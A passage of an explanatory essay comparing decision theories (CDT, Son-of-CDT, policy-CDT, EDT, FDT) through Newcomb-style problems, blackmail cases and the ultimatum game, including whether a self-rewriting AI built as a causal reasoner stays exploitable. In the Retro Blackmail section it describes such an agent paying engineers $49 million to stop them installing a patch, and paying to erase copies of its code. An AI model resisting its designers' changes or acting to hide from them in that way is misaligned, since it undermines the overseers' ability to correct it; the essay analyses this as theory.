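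Arbital summarises the result as a program that follows an LDT, such as FDT, about correlations formed after 7 a.m., and CDT about correlations formed before. The agent doesn't need to know which problems lie ahead, because the rule covers all of them. The successor cooperates with a clone made after 7 a.m. but defects against one made earlier, even if that clone has rewritten itself in exactly the same way. The two identical programs then get 1 point each instead of 2, although each would cooperate with a copy made after 7.

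The time on the clock is only a convenient approximation of a causal boundary. Arbital's *Son of CDT* states more exactly that the successor acts as if it controlled those things that are logically correlated with its choices and also causally downstream of its creation. Something can happen well after 7 a.m. without being downstream of the rewriting. Suppose a predictor copies the agent's code at 6:59, locks the copy away, and runs it at noon to forecast what the agent will do. The copy contains the old program, so the predictor has to work out from it what the agent wrote a minute later. A good enough predictor will get this right, but its forecast would have been the same if the agent had accidentally written something else. The successor therefore treats the noon forecast like one made at 6:59.

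| What the forecast or copy depends on | Did the rewriting at 7 a.m. affect it? | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|
| A scan made at 8 a.m. | Yes | Takes one box |
| A scan made at 6 a.m., used at 9 a.m. | No | Takes both boxes |
| A snapshot from 6:59 a.m., run at noon | No | Takes both boxes |
| The agent's behaviour during the morning | Yes | Takes one box |
| A clone made at 8 a.m. | Yes | Cooperates |
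| A clone made at 6 a.m. | No | Defects |

Two predictors could make the same forecast at noon with equal accuracy, and the successor would still treat them differently. It takes one box if the predictor watched it that morning, and both boxes if the predictor relied only on the snapshot. An outsider would have to know how the predictor reached its forecast, as well as when, to say what the successor will do.

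The boundary also stays where it is. According to Arbital, if Son-of-CDT writes further programs, they will all give the same special status to the moment when the original causal reasoner first wrote code. A program written at noon that moved the boundary to noon would lose the million in any problem based on a scan taken between 7 and noon. The successor would see moving the boundary to before 7 as giving up $1,000 for nothing.

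People can perhaps rewrite themselves just by making up their minds. In the online discussion *can you control the past*, one participant imagines Alice proposing to Bob that they commit now to one-boxing, in case they ever meet a predictor with access to how they decide. A commenter replies that this would get them the million only from predictors who examined them after the conversation. They would still ignore the correlation between their choice and any forecast made earlier.

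### Whether the successor has a simple form

Some people who have discussed Son-of-CDT doubt that Arbital's summary describes it correctly. One suggestion is that a causal reasoner would rewrite itself as a pure LDT agent, without the exception, because that agent would make more money in problems based on old forecasts. The case of the 6 a.m. scan shows why a causal reasoner would disagree. It wants the successor that will *cause* the best results, and it calculates that the exception adds $1,000 each time it applies. It would be indifferent between the two successors only if it were sure that it would never face a forecast based on its old code.

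A more far-reaching doubt is whether the successor has any general form. A causal reasoner choosing a program cares about everything the program will cause, including how other people react to reading it. If a rich eccentric paid $1,000,000 to every program that chose in alphabetical order, and the agent expected to meet him, it might well write a program that chose alphabetically. If somebody powerful had a grudge against LDT agents, the agent would avoid writing a program that resembled one. On this view, Son-of-CDT just means whatever program would have the best effects in the agent's world, so nobody can describe it without knowing who is in that world.

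These examples are unfair problems by the critics' standard. Arbital's summary is more plausible if the agent expects only fair problems, in which other parties respond only to its behaviour. The agent then has no reason to prefer one way of producing that behaviour over another.

Even then, the best behaviour depends on which problems the agent is likely to face. Schwarz shows this with a case called Newcomb's Revenge, which has the usual two boxes. A demon has worked out what the agent would do in the *original* Newcomb's problem, and has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes there. Every agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but one that has committed itself to one-boxing in the original problem gets $1,000, while one that would two-box gets $1,001,000.

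With perfect predictors, an agent that commits to one-boxing in the original problem gains $999,000 if it faces that problem and loses $1,000,000 if it faces the Revenge. The commitment pays only if the original is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge. Schwarz sees no reason to think either problem is more far-fetched, and concludes that nobody can say which disposition is better without knowing more about the world. A reader objected that people constantly meet others who reward them for seeming trustworthy, as the original predictor does, but seldom meet anyone like the demon.

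Newcomb's Revenge threatens Arbital's summary less than the alphabetical eccentric does. The demon responds to how the agent would behave in some situation, so the problem is fair by Arbital's definition. A successor that counted the later effects of its whole disposition could weigh the two problems by their probabilities and commit itself accordingly. It would follow the same rule in every world, though its behaviour would vary. The eccentric rewards the rule itself, and no fixed rule can be best regardless of what other people choose to reward.

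### The case for building a causal reasoner anyway

Supporters of the proposal argue that the agent should choose its own code because the best code has no simple form. Suppose designers have settled what they want an AI system to achieve and are choosing the code that will select its actions. If the code can affect the world only through those actions, they can do no better than a causal reasoner, because it picks the actions with the best effects. If the code can affect the world in other ways, for instance because other parties read it, the best code depends on who those parties are and how they will respond, which the designers may not know.

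A capable causal reasoner with the right goals can investigate whether a different program would achieve them better. It can stop its own program and start another on the same computer, and it can estimate the effects of doing so as it would for any other act. It will switch as soon as it finds a program that would do better. By construction, the new program is the one it expects to bring about the best results, given everything it knows about its surroundings. If an FDT agent would do very well in those surroundings, the successor should be much like an FDT agent. The designers would then get most of the benefit of a better decision theory without having to discover it.

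The proposal also avoids a practical difficulty with logical decision theories. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that nobody had found a satisfactory way to formalise the reasoning these theories depend on. They don't think CDT is ready to use either. It requires a causal model in which the agent's action is a single, separate item, and they doubt that designers can always build such a model for an agent that is made of physical parts or spread over several machines.

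The argument assumes that the original agent has the right goals, can pass them on intact, and can predict a program's effects well enough to choose well. It also takes the "best" successor to be the one that causal reasoning favors at the moment of rewriting. Soares and Fallenstein's timeline shows that this choice depends on when the agent rewrites itself. An agent that first gets the chance at t=3 will install a program that defects and will regard that program as optimal. In their terms, the agent has an incentive to get better at hitting its target but no incentive to change the target.

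Even designers who reason causally themselves have a reason not to switch on a plain causal reasoner. Suppose they switch the agent on at 6 a.m., a predictor scans it at 6:30, and it rewrites itself at 7. Their choice of code causes what the scan finds, so they would prefer to start with a program that takes one box when it meets this predictor. That program would get the million from a perfect predictor. A causal reasoner rewriting itself at 7 treats the scan as settled, so its successor takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

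Supporters accept that the original agent may do badly until it has replaced itself, but they expect it to do so quickly. If nobody sees the code before then, the designers and the agent will want the same successor. But if somebody keeps a copy of the original code, even a short delay matters, because a blackmailer could use that copy long afterwards to predict what the rewritten agent will do.

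## The case for another way of choosing

Anyone who concludes that causal reasoners lose too much has to say how an agent should choose instead. Most proposals change CDT in one or both of two ways, which MacDermott and colleagues distinguish using causal diagrams. In the first, which they call updatelessness, the agent chooses a rule for acting instead of a single act, and ignores what it has since observed when it compares rules. In the second, the agent counts more things as depending on its choice, including whatever follows logically from the output of its program.

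In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an updateless causal reasoner leaves the $1,000 behind even when it can see the million, because following that rule causes the predictor to supply the million. The same agent still defects against its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because changing its own rule doesn't affect the copy's. To cooperate for reasons like FDT's, it would also have to treat the copy's move as a logical consequence of its own program.

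### Choosing a policy by causal reasoning

Oesterheld and Conitzer call the version of CDT that follows a plan made in advance, described earlier, policy-CDT. It stops the buyer from paying $0.20 to cancel the Adversarial Offer, but it doesn't stop him from buying a box if Tuesday's offer is his only decision. It may not protect him even when he can plan on Monday. The seller made the prediction the day before, so the best plan by causal reasoning is to not cancel the offer and to buy whichever box seems more likely to be full. That plan loses him $0.25 on average, which is more than the $0.20 he would have paid to cancel.

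He would do better if he had started planning on Saturday. His plan could then affect what the seller finds when she studies him on Sunday. A plan to buy box 1 would be worth −$0.25 and a plan to buy nothing would be worth $0, so he would refuse. The advice therefore depends on when he starts planning, and the theory needs a rule for choosing that date.

Oesterheld and Conitzer try starting policy-CDT just before the first decision in the story. That is why, in the earlier example, an unrelated choice about a peppermint could turn a two-boxer into a one-boxer, even if the agent didn't expect to meet a predictor when it made that choice. Policy-CDT thus violates what the philosopher Edward McClennen called separability, the principle that advice about a situation shouldn't depend on which decisions the agent faced before it.

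It is also unclear whose plan should count. Suppose the buyer's wife makes Monday's decision, and the couple share a bank account, the same beliefs and the same decision theory. If both follow ordinary CDT, she pays the $0.20. Oesterheld and Conitzer say they don't know what policy-CDT should advise here, since neither spouse makes both decisions.

Planning as early as possible doesn't solve the problem. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. No plan the agent makes can change that DNA, so a causal planner takes both boxes however early it starts.

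Soares and Fallenstein nevertheless think choosing policies is an improvement. An agent that chooses policies can always choose one that responds to each observation as an ordinary agent would, but an ordinary agent can't always imitate the best policy. They consider this only half the fix, because a causal planner, like Son-of-CDT, still can't influence forecasts based on its earlier code.

### Allowing for being the simulation

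Another proposal keeps the causal formula and changes what the agent believes about its own position. It develops the idea behind Neal's defence of CDT, that an agent which may be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to take one box. If s is its probability of being the simulation, causal reasoning favours one-boxing when:

s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000, which means s > 1/1001

If both possibilities are equally likely, one-boxing is ahead by $499,500.

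This assumes that the simulated agent wants the real one to be rich. An agent that cared only about itself would have no stake in the result if it were the simulation, so it should choose as if it were real and take both boxes. Neal accepts this but finds such indifference bizarre, because the agent and its simulation have nearly identical thoughts and neither can tell which it is. Neal adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared nothing for a near-duplicate would seem to have no reason to care about their own future self.

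A less accurate predictor makes s harder to estimate. Cooper and colleagues describe one who tosses a coin and is right 75% of the time. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the box. On tails, she runs one simulation of the agent and predicts that the agent will choose as it did. Philosophers have long disagreed about probabilities in cases where a coin toss determines how many times someone faces the same situation. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it between the real agent and the simulation, which makes s one quarter. "Thirders" count three equally likely positions (real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails), which makes s one third. One-boxing is ahead by $249,250 if s is one quarter and by about $332,667 if it is one third.

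The method of counting matters when the predictor is barely better than chance. Suppose she runs the simulation with probability λ and otherwise guesses, so that her accuracy is (1 + λ)/2. A thirder's s is λ/(1 + λ), which exceeds 1/1001 when λ is above 0.001, or when her accuracy is above 50.05%. One-boxers start to earn more on average at exactly the same accuracy. A halfer's s is λ/2, so a halfer keeps taking both boxes until the predictor's accuracy reaches about 50.1%.

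Cooper and colleagues ask how far this agreement extends. They call a policy optimal in advance if agents who follow it do best on average, counting everything that varies with the policy. Earlier work had shown that such a policy is always ratifiable for a causal reasoner who counts as thirders do, provided that the only parties whose behaviour depends on the agent's are exact copies of it. Cooper and colleagues allow the other party's behaviour to be some other function of the agent's probability of choosing each act. What they can prove depends on that function:

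| The function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial in those probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients | A fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and the optimal policy is ratifiable |
| Any continuous function | Simulations can approximate it, with ratifiable policies that approach the optimal ones |
| Any differentiable function | Suitable beliefs about one's position make the optimal policy ratifiable, even without a model of simulations |
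| A function with sudden jumps | In at least one problem, no reasonable beliefs make the optimal policy ratifiable |

"Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a position that cannot arise. An example of a sudden jump is a predictor who reads the agent's program and rewards only a probability of exactly 100%. The positive results also assume that each party randomises independently every time it acts, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary.

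These theorems show that causal reasoning permits the best policy, but it may permit others too. In one example, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with her twin Theodora, who chooses twice because a drug erases her memory of the first time. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates.

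If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates each time with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. She would behave in just this way if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and did what most of them did with probability 5/6, and the opposite otherwise. That makes six simulations and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Three policies are then ratifiable:

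| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Her average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 |
| About 36% | 1.68 |
| About 88% | 2.19 |

The list contains both the best policy available and the worst. The causal test only checks that no slight shift towards another act would improve the average. A policy that minimises the average can pass this test as well as one that maximises it, because the slope is zero at both points. A causal reasoner who expects to cooperate 36% of the time therefore has no causal reason to change.

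In some problems, the argument also needs the agent to assign a much higher probability to being simulated than in Newcomb's. In Counterfactual Blackmail, suppose the agent expects its real self to pay. If it is the simulation, refusing prevents the threat and saves $100 million, but if it is real, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. It should refuse only if its chance of being simulated is above one third. With one simulation and one real agent, the chance is one half, so it should refuse.

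Cooper and colleagues' version of CDT does not solve the buyer's problem in the Adversarial Offer. They acknowledge that it works badly when an agent can't randomise, and the original offer rules out any randomness that the seller can't foresee. Suppose a seller who predicts perfectly has simulated the buyer once, and the buyer expects to decline. If he is real, both boxes are full and buying one would gain him $2. If he is the simulation, choosing a box would make the seller leave it empty, but this would cost the real buyer nothing, since he is going to decline. Buying therefore looks better. But if he expects to buy box 1, box 2 looks better whether he is real or simulated, so he again has no ratifiable choice.

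### Going by the evidence

Evidential decision theory is the oldest alternative to CDT and the simplest to state. An evidential reasoner takes one box in Newcomb's problem. It also declines the Adversarial Offer, because it expects to lose 25 cents on either box. The theory's weakness is that an evidential reasoner may pay for good news that the payment does not cause.

Evidential Blackmail, described earlier, shows how expensive this can be. The evidential reasoner pays the researcher $100 million because it sees paying as proof that there is no $150 million scandal. Soares and Fallenstein's figures give these average losses:

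| What the agent does if asked | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Receives the request and pays $100 million | Receives no request and loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse | Receives no request and loses nothing | Receives the request and loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The scandal is equally likely in both rows, so the payments achieve nothing. Researchers who can predict evidential reasoners therefore have a motive to look for them, just as box sellers have a motive to look for causal reasoners.

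This scheme, however, requires much better forecasts than the Adversarial Offer, which works at any accuracy above 50%. Soares and Fallenstein assume a perfect predictor. If the researcher sometimes misjudges what the agent would do, an agent that means to refuse may have received the request by mistake, and a mistake is more likely than a scandal that has only a 0.4% chance. The researcher must be right about 99.8% of the time before an evidential reasoner would pay. If the scandal had a 50% chance, 83% accuracy would be enough, but the researcher would have fewer chances to collect.

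EDT also has difficulty with acts the agent is sure it won't perform, because a probability conditional on something impossible is undefined. Soares and Fallenstein show that very unlikely acts cause trouble too. In their example, an agent will almost certainly make a poor choice, and would make the best one only if a cosmic ray had disrupted its circuits. EDT therefore treats making the best choice as evidence that the agent has been damaged and needs a costly reset, which makes that choice look bad. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an evidential reasoner's choices depend too much on what it already believes about itself.

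Choosing a policy would fix some of this. An evidential reasoner that compared the two rows of the table before any request arrived would plan to refuse. It would also plan to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker and to refuse in Counterfactual Blackmail. It would still take one box when the predictor had used its DNA, because its plan would be evidence about its genes even though it couldn't change them. Cooper and colleagues use this standard to judge what is optimal in advance. Choosing a policy doesn't remove the smoking lesion objection, because on the usual reading a plan to smoke is still evidence of having the lesion.

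### Supposing a different output

Functional decision theory is meant to use an act's correlation with a prediction while ignoring its correlation with the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the difference with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, we can be confident that the other will too, because both displays depend on the same arithmetic. Likewise, an agent's act and an accurate forecast of it both depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. The lesion doesn't compute or model that procedure, so it doesn't depend on the output in this way.

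The formula is like that of CDT except for what the agent supposes itself to set:

FDT: expected utility of a = Σ P(o | do(output of the procedure = a)) × U(o)

To use this formula, the agent needs a diagram of the problem that includes the output of its procedure. In Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the output to the act and another to the prediction. Setting the output changes both, so the agent values one-boxing and two-boxing just as an evidential reasoner does.

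In the smoking lesion problem, an FDT agent smokes because its output does not affect whether it has the lesion. It refuses to pay in Evidential Blackmail for a similar reason, since its output affects whether it receives a request but not whether there is a scandal. In the Adversarial Offer, the seller's forecast does depend on the agent's output, so the agent values each box at 75 cents and declines to pay a dollar for one.

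Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent has no reason to take both boxes, even though knowing it will take only the opaque one makes it nearly sure that box is full. When the agent considers changing its mind, it doesn't hold the contents fixed. If its procedure had output "two boxes", the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the opaque box empty.

### What else would have been different

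A fixed program with a fixed input has only one possible output, so asking what would follow if it gave another is like asking what would follow if 6288 plus 1048 did not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions. Their formula works only if someone supplies a diagram showing what depends on the output, and they call finding a way to work out those dependencies "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory.

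An agent could ask what would happen if it used a different procedure, which is at least possible. But the predictor has modelled the procedure the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent would have to imagine that the predictor's model had also given a different output, which brings back the original difficulty.

Schwarz, who reviewed the paper for a philosophy journal, raises three worries about these suppositions. Mathematicians often suppose something false to derive a contradiction from it, and by the usual rules of logic anything follows from a contradiction. If an FDT agent reasoned this way, it could suppose that its procedure outputs "two boxes" and derive both that the opaque box is empty and that it holds a million.

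An agent might avoid that by limiting what it infers, but Schwarz thinks its beliefs would then violate the laws of probability. It would have to remain certain of elementary arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares say an existing mathematical foundation for CDT carries over to their theory, but Schwarz doubts this because that foundation requires coherent probabilities.

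It is also unclear how much the supposition changes. If the procedure gave a different answer to this problem, it might give different answers to others too. The agent might then choose an act in this problem because of the benefits of acting differently in another.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that ordinary people often notice when someone is predicting them and take it into account. The comparison with mathematicians is partly apt while an agent is still deliberating, because the agent doesn't yet know what its procedure will output. But FDT's advice also depends on which other facts the agent should suppose are different along with the output, and the comparison doesn't settle that.

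Schwarz also thinks FDT gives bad advice even when the supposition is clear. Besides the $1 blackmail demand described earlier, he offers a case called Procreation. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT advised against having children, he would probably never have been born. So if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable, while a causal reasoner in his position stays childless and is happier.

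A defender of FDT could answer, as with blackmail, that the comparison should include people who were never born because their fathers reasoned differently. The defender can't easily dismiss the case as contrived to punish agents who follow FDT, because the son's outcome, like that of an agent playing against its copy, depends on what someone else using the same procedure does. But in Procreation the father acted long ago and the son already knows the result, so it is harder to believe that he should act for the sake of having been born.

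Schwarz would rather change what agents care about than how they choose. If an agent playing against its copy cared as much about the copy's payoff as its own, each outcome would be worth the sum of the two payoffs. Cooperating would be worth 4 if the copy cooperated and 3 if it defected, while defecting would be worth 3 and 2 respectively, so a causal reasoner would cooperate. But it would also cooperate with a selfish opponent whose payoff it valued as much as its own, and get nothing for itself.

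Schwarz's causal reasoner would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. He accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes in a world like ours if they followed FDT, but he doesn't think this makes their choices rational.

### Comparing theories by what happens when people adopt them

To claim that one decision theory outperforms another, we need a standard of performance. Sjölander proposes one in his 2026 model. He imagines a policy-maker who could make a whole population follow a given decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would give people the highest average utility. Unlike FDT's central supposition, this scenario is logically possible. The policy-maker changes how people reason, and a predictor who can observe the effects of that change may revise her forecasts.

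Sjölander interprets CDT as choosing the act that would be best on average for the population. He contrasts it with a new rule, personal decision theory, under which each agent chooses the act it expects to be best for itself. Suppose smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest. If everyone followed CDT in his sense, everyone would smoke and 40% would be harmed. Under personal decision theory, only those who would benefit would smoke.

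He proves that no theory does better than personal decision theory if agents' beliefs are accurate and a theory affects their utility only through the acts it recommends. Under the same conditions, CDT does at least as well as EDT. Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because following a theory may also change what the predictor forecasts. Personal decision theory recommends two-boxing there, so it does no better than CDT, and it does worse than EDT when the forecasts depend strongly enough on how people reason.

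The model doesn't favour FDT over EDT in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander assumes that theories recommending the same act to everyone lead to the same forecasts, so people earn the same amount under any theory that makes everyone take one box. His standard also addresses what a policy-maker should teach, a question similar to the one Schwarz's engineer faces. A two-boxer can agree that the policy-maker should teach one-boxing and still deny that a person whose boxes are already filled should take only one.

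### How the theories choose

The table below assumes that predictors are accurate enough for each problem to work as intended, and that the agent can't randomise. The row for possible simulations assumes that the predictor runs a simulation and that the simulated agent shares the real agent's goals. A causal planner that starts only after the prediction, as in the single Adversarial Offer, makes the same choice as CDT.

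| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Adversarial Offer | Counterfactual Blackmail | Evidential Blackmail | Hitchhiker, once in the city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Buys | Pays | Refuses | Keeps the money |
| CDT, with a policy chosen before the prediction | One box | Declines | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| CDT, allowing for being a simulation | One box | No stable choice | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
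| EDT | One box | Declines | Pays | Pays | Keeps the money |
| EDT, with a policy chosen in advance | One box | Declines | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| FDT | One box | Declines | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

Three of the rows are identical, so these five problems can't distinguish between them. The causal planner differs from the other two when a forecast is based on something older than its plan, such as its DNA. FDT and the evidential planner differ on the smoking lesion, at least for those who think that an evidential reasoner would abstain. FDT gives the answer its supporters want there only because someone has already drawn a diagram in which the lesion doesn't depend on the output.

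## Whether the rewritten agent can still be exploited

Every alternative to CDT has unsolved difficulties, so letting a causal reasoner repair itself would be attractive if the repaired agent would lose little to exploitation. Critics give two reasons to think it would still lose a great deal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who works from the agent's old code. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed FDT with Soares, argues that stubborn bargainers could treat a causal reasoner's descendants as badly as the original.

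### Blackmail from old code

Soares and Fallenstein call their case Retro Blackmail. The sums are the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail: a virus would cost the agent and a researcher $150 million each, and the agent can stop it by paying $100 million. The order of events is new:

1. The researcher gets a copy of the agent's original code.
2. The agent, which knows the situation, has a chance to rewrite itself.
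3. The researcher works out from the original code whether the agent will have rewritten itself and whether it will pay.
4. If confident of payment, the researcher releases the virus and demands the money.

The agent could protect itself at step 2 by installing a patch that makes it refuse all such demands. If the original code were going to install the patch, the researcher would foresee this and leave the agent alone. The agent knows all this and the patch is free, but because it reasons causally, it declines the patch.

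The agent reasons that the researcher will be studying a separate instance of its original program, which will make its own decision about the patch. Nothing the agent does now can affect that decision. It therefore considers four cases:

| | Instance installs the patch | Instance declines the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs the patch | No virus, loses nothing | Virus, refuses, loses $150 million |
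| Agent declines the patch | No virus, loses nothing | Virus, pays, loses $100 million |

Let q be the agent's probability that the instance declines. Its expected losses are then:

Installing the patch: q × $150 million

Declining the patch: q × $100 million

Declining looks better by q × $50 million. The agent would be indifferent if it were certain that the instance would install the patch, but any doubt makes it decline. At a q of 1%, installing the patch looks $500,000 worse than declining.

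The agent also has good reason to think q is high, because the instance runs the same program and will do the same calculation. If q is 1, the patch seems to cost the agent $50 million, and Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would pay $49 million to prevent the patch from being installed. If its engineers were about to install the patch and would stop for that price, the agent would pay them and later pay the researcher $100 million, losing $149 million in total. It would still think that stopping the patch had saved it $1 million.

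Critics make the same complaint here as about the game against a copy. The agent and the instance run the same program on the same problem, so they make the same choice, and two of the four outcomes in the table cannot occur. An FDT agent compares the other two. It loses nothing if both install the patch and $100 million if both decline, so it installs the patch. An evidential reasoner would install it too, because that would be excellent evidence that the instance had done the same.

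The researcher does nothing to stop the agent from protecting itself, though going back to an earlier version of the agent may seem like cheating. The agent turns down a free patch because it believes the patch comes too late to help. This makes the fault harder to repair than a causal reasoner's usual trouble with predictors. An agent that expects someone to scan it next week sees that its program will lose money and changes it, whereas the agent in Retro Blackmail finds nothing wrong with its program.

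An earlier chance to rewrite itself would not help the agent. Soares and Fallenstein point out that it would decline the patch even before the researcher got the code, if the researcher was going to get the original version. Choosing a whole policy by causal reasoning would not help either, because the agent would still hold the instance's decision fixed and make the same calculation.

Nor does the danger pass with time, since anyone who keeps the original code can use it to make a new threat years later.

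### What the case depends on

This result assumes that the researcher has the agent's original code and bases the forecast on it, and that the agent treats the forecast as independent of its own choice. The result can change if any of these assumptions fails.

The researcher may not need all of the code. Declining the patch looks better at every value of q above zero, so it may be enough to know that the original program reasoned causally and had the chance to rewrite itself. An agent that wants to keep this from the researcher has a causal reason to act early. If erasing the last copy of its code would leave the researcher too unsure to release the virus, the agent would pay up to $100 million to erase it, even though it refuses a free patch that would make the old code harmless.

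If the researcher may also look at the agent's current program, installing the patch has a good causal effect, because the researcher may see it and hold back. Suppose the agent is sure that the instance will decline, and assigns probability c to the researcher inspecting the new program before acting. Installing the patch then costs (1 − c) × $150 million on average, and declining it costs $100 million, so the agent installs the patch if c is above one third. A researcher who wants the money would therefore want the agent to believe that there will be no inspection.

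The forecast must also depend on how the agent reasons. Neal suggests that even FDT may recommend two-boxing if the predictor only sorts people into categories, because such a predictor doesn't model the agent's decision procedure. A blackmailer who knew only that wealthy trading systems usually pay wouldn't model it either. No agent could deter this blackmailer by installing the patch, so declining it would not be a fault specific to causal reasoners.

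Sjölander's test is whether changing the agent's decision theory would change the forecast. In Retro Blackmail, that depends on when the change happens. The forecast would change if the designers put a different decision theory into the original code, but not if an engineer unexpectedly replaced the agent's program after the theft, because the researcher would still be working from the old one.

That engineer could not protect the agent even by installing FDT. The researcher would expect the old program's successor to pay, and would therefore release the virus. The FDT agent would recognize that the researcher had modelled a different procedure, so its refusal could not have prevented the threat. It would pay, because paying would cost it $100 million and refusing would cost it $150 million.

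The remaining condition is that the agent treats the forecast as independent of its choice. It might not if it thought it could be the instance the researcher is running. The calculation is then the same as in Counterfactual Blackmail, so an agent that expects its real self to decline should install the patch if its chance of being that instance is above one third.

Cooper and colleagues explain how this differs from FDT. An agent that may be a simulation influences either the prediction or the real act, but not both. An FDT agent counts itself as influencing both, so it doesn't need to estimate its chance of being simulated.

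The researcher might instead prove what the code will do without running it, and then there is no simulation that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. On one view, an agent should judge whether something is a possible version of itself only by how that thing behaves, and an accurate prediction matches the agent's behaviour. A causal reasoner that accepted this view could have a reason to install the patch, but ordinary CDT doesn't require it to.

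When all the conditions hold, the agent loses $100 million that an agent with different original code would have kept. A causal theorist can still give Lewis's reply that the agent did the best it could, since the stolen code had already put it in a bad position. That reply doesn't much help the agent's designers, because their choice of original code does cause the forecast.

### Stubborn bargainers and the next generation

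Yudkowsky's argument is broader because it doesn't begin with a theft. In an online discussion in 2018, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen asked why anyone expected a superintelligent causal reasoner with the right goals to fail. Cohen accepted that it would soon replace itself, but he trusted whatever replacement it chose and put the chance of a good outcome above 99%.

Yudkowsky replied with the ultimatum game, in which an LDT responder can hold out for $9.99 of the $10 and leave a causal proposer with one cent. He argued that the proposer's successors would get the same result. When the causal proposer considers what successor to build, it finds that the responder will reject less than $9.99 from any of them. It thinks it can't change this, so it builds one that offers $9.99.

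The online article *ultimatum game* explains how the responder can reach such a policy when each player knows the other's algorithm. With offers in whole dollars, the responder searches for a proof that some policy would gain it $10, then tries smaller sums. It can settle on rejecting offers below $9 because it can foresee that the proposer will discover this policy by simulation and offer $9.

Cohen asked whether the agent could work this out and make itself unexploitable before any such responder existed. Yudkowsky said no, because the agent would predict that a later LDT agent would ignore the attempt. But he thought CDT might be good enough for a first, limited system, provided the system considered only things close to it in space, time and probability, lacked general superintelligence, and couldn't rewrite itself freely.

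Much depends on how sure the causal reasoner is that the responder will ignore its attempt. Suppose it can build either a successor that gives in or a firm one that never offers more than $5. The successor would get:

| Successor | Responder refuses less than $9.99 from any descendant | Responder reacts to the successor's own program |
|---|---|---|
| Gives in | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| Never offers more than $5 | $0 | $5 |

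If x is the probability that the responder reacts to the successor's program, the firm successor is worth 5x dollars and the other successor is worth one cent. The causal reasoner should therefore build the firm successor if x is above 0.2%. Doing so risks only a cent, whereas the patch in Retro Blackmail risks an extra $50 million. The successor inherits the weakness only if the causal reasoner is almost certain that nothing it builds will affect the responder's behavior.

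A responder could make its demand more effective by asking for less. If the causal reasoner thinks x is 10%, a firm successor is worth 50 cents, so the responder must leave more than 50 cents to make giving in look better. The responder could still take more than $9 of the $10, which is most of what Yudkowsky claimed.

The responder also has a motive to be stubborn. If it reacts to each successor's program, causal reasoners will build firm successors and it will get $5. If it refuses less than $9.99 from every successor, it will get $9.99 from those whose makers foresaw the refusal and nothing from the firm ones. Stubbornness earns more if slightly more than half of the makers foresee it. But this assumes that they can foresee it, and Cohen's agent would choose its successor before the responder existed. To build a successor that accepts one cent, it would have to predict an unknown future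 agent's policy with more than 99.8% confidence.

### Which agents count as descendants

Cohen's main objection was that a responder can't single out a causal reasoner's offspring. The causal reasoner can take any action that leads to another agent existing, on any computer and at any later time. If it can create an agent that the responder would treat fairly, it will. The responder can only prevent this by treating every agent that the causal reasoner could create as its offspring.

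The broadest definition of a descendant would include every later agent that an earlier causal reasoner could have made more or less likely to exist. Some humans reason causally, and they have already affected which AI systems people build. A responder using this definition would therefore have to demand $9.99 from practically everyone. Designers would gain nothing by giving their system a different decision theory, because the responder would treat it as a descendant either way.

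A narrower definition would include only later agents with goals similar to the causal reasoner's. This would cover a successor that the agent built to continue its work. But it would also cover any AI system with humanlike goals, even one designed to use FDT, because causal reasoners with humanlike goals have already existed.

The responder might instead count only agents that a causal reasoner made on purpose. It would also have to count agents that those agents made on purpose, and so on, because otherwise the causal reasoner could build an intermediary whose own creations would be exempt. Cohen argues that this definition would again include almost any advanced AI system. It would be enough for one researcher who contributed to the system to reason causally, or to have done so before deliberately changing their mind. It would also be enough for a researcher to have an ancestor who reasoned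 causally, unless someone in the line of descent was born by accident. Cohen asks whether an LDT agent would really be offered a single cent because its human creator had such an ancestor.

Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT, the program a causal reasoner would replace itself with, is a particular algorithm. Causal reasoners should all tend to build it, so it is as well defined as CDT itself. The responder could then recognise it by its program without knowing its ancestry. According to Arbital, the successor and all its descendants attach special importance to the moment when the causal reasoner first wrote code, a feature the responder might look for.

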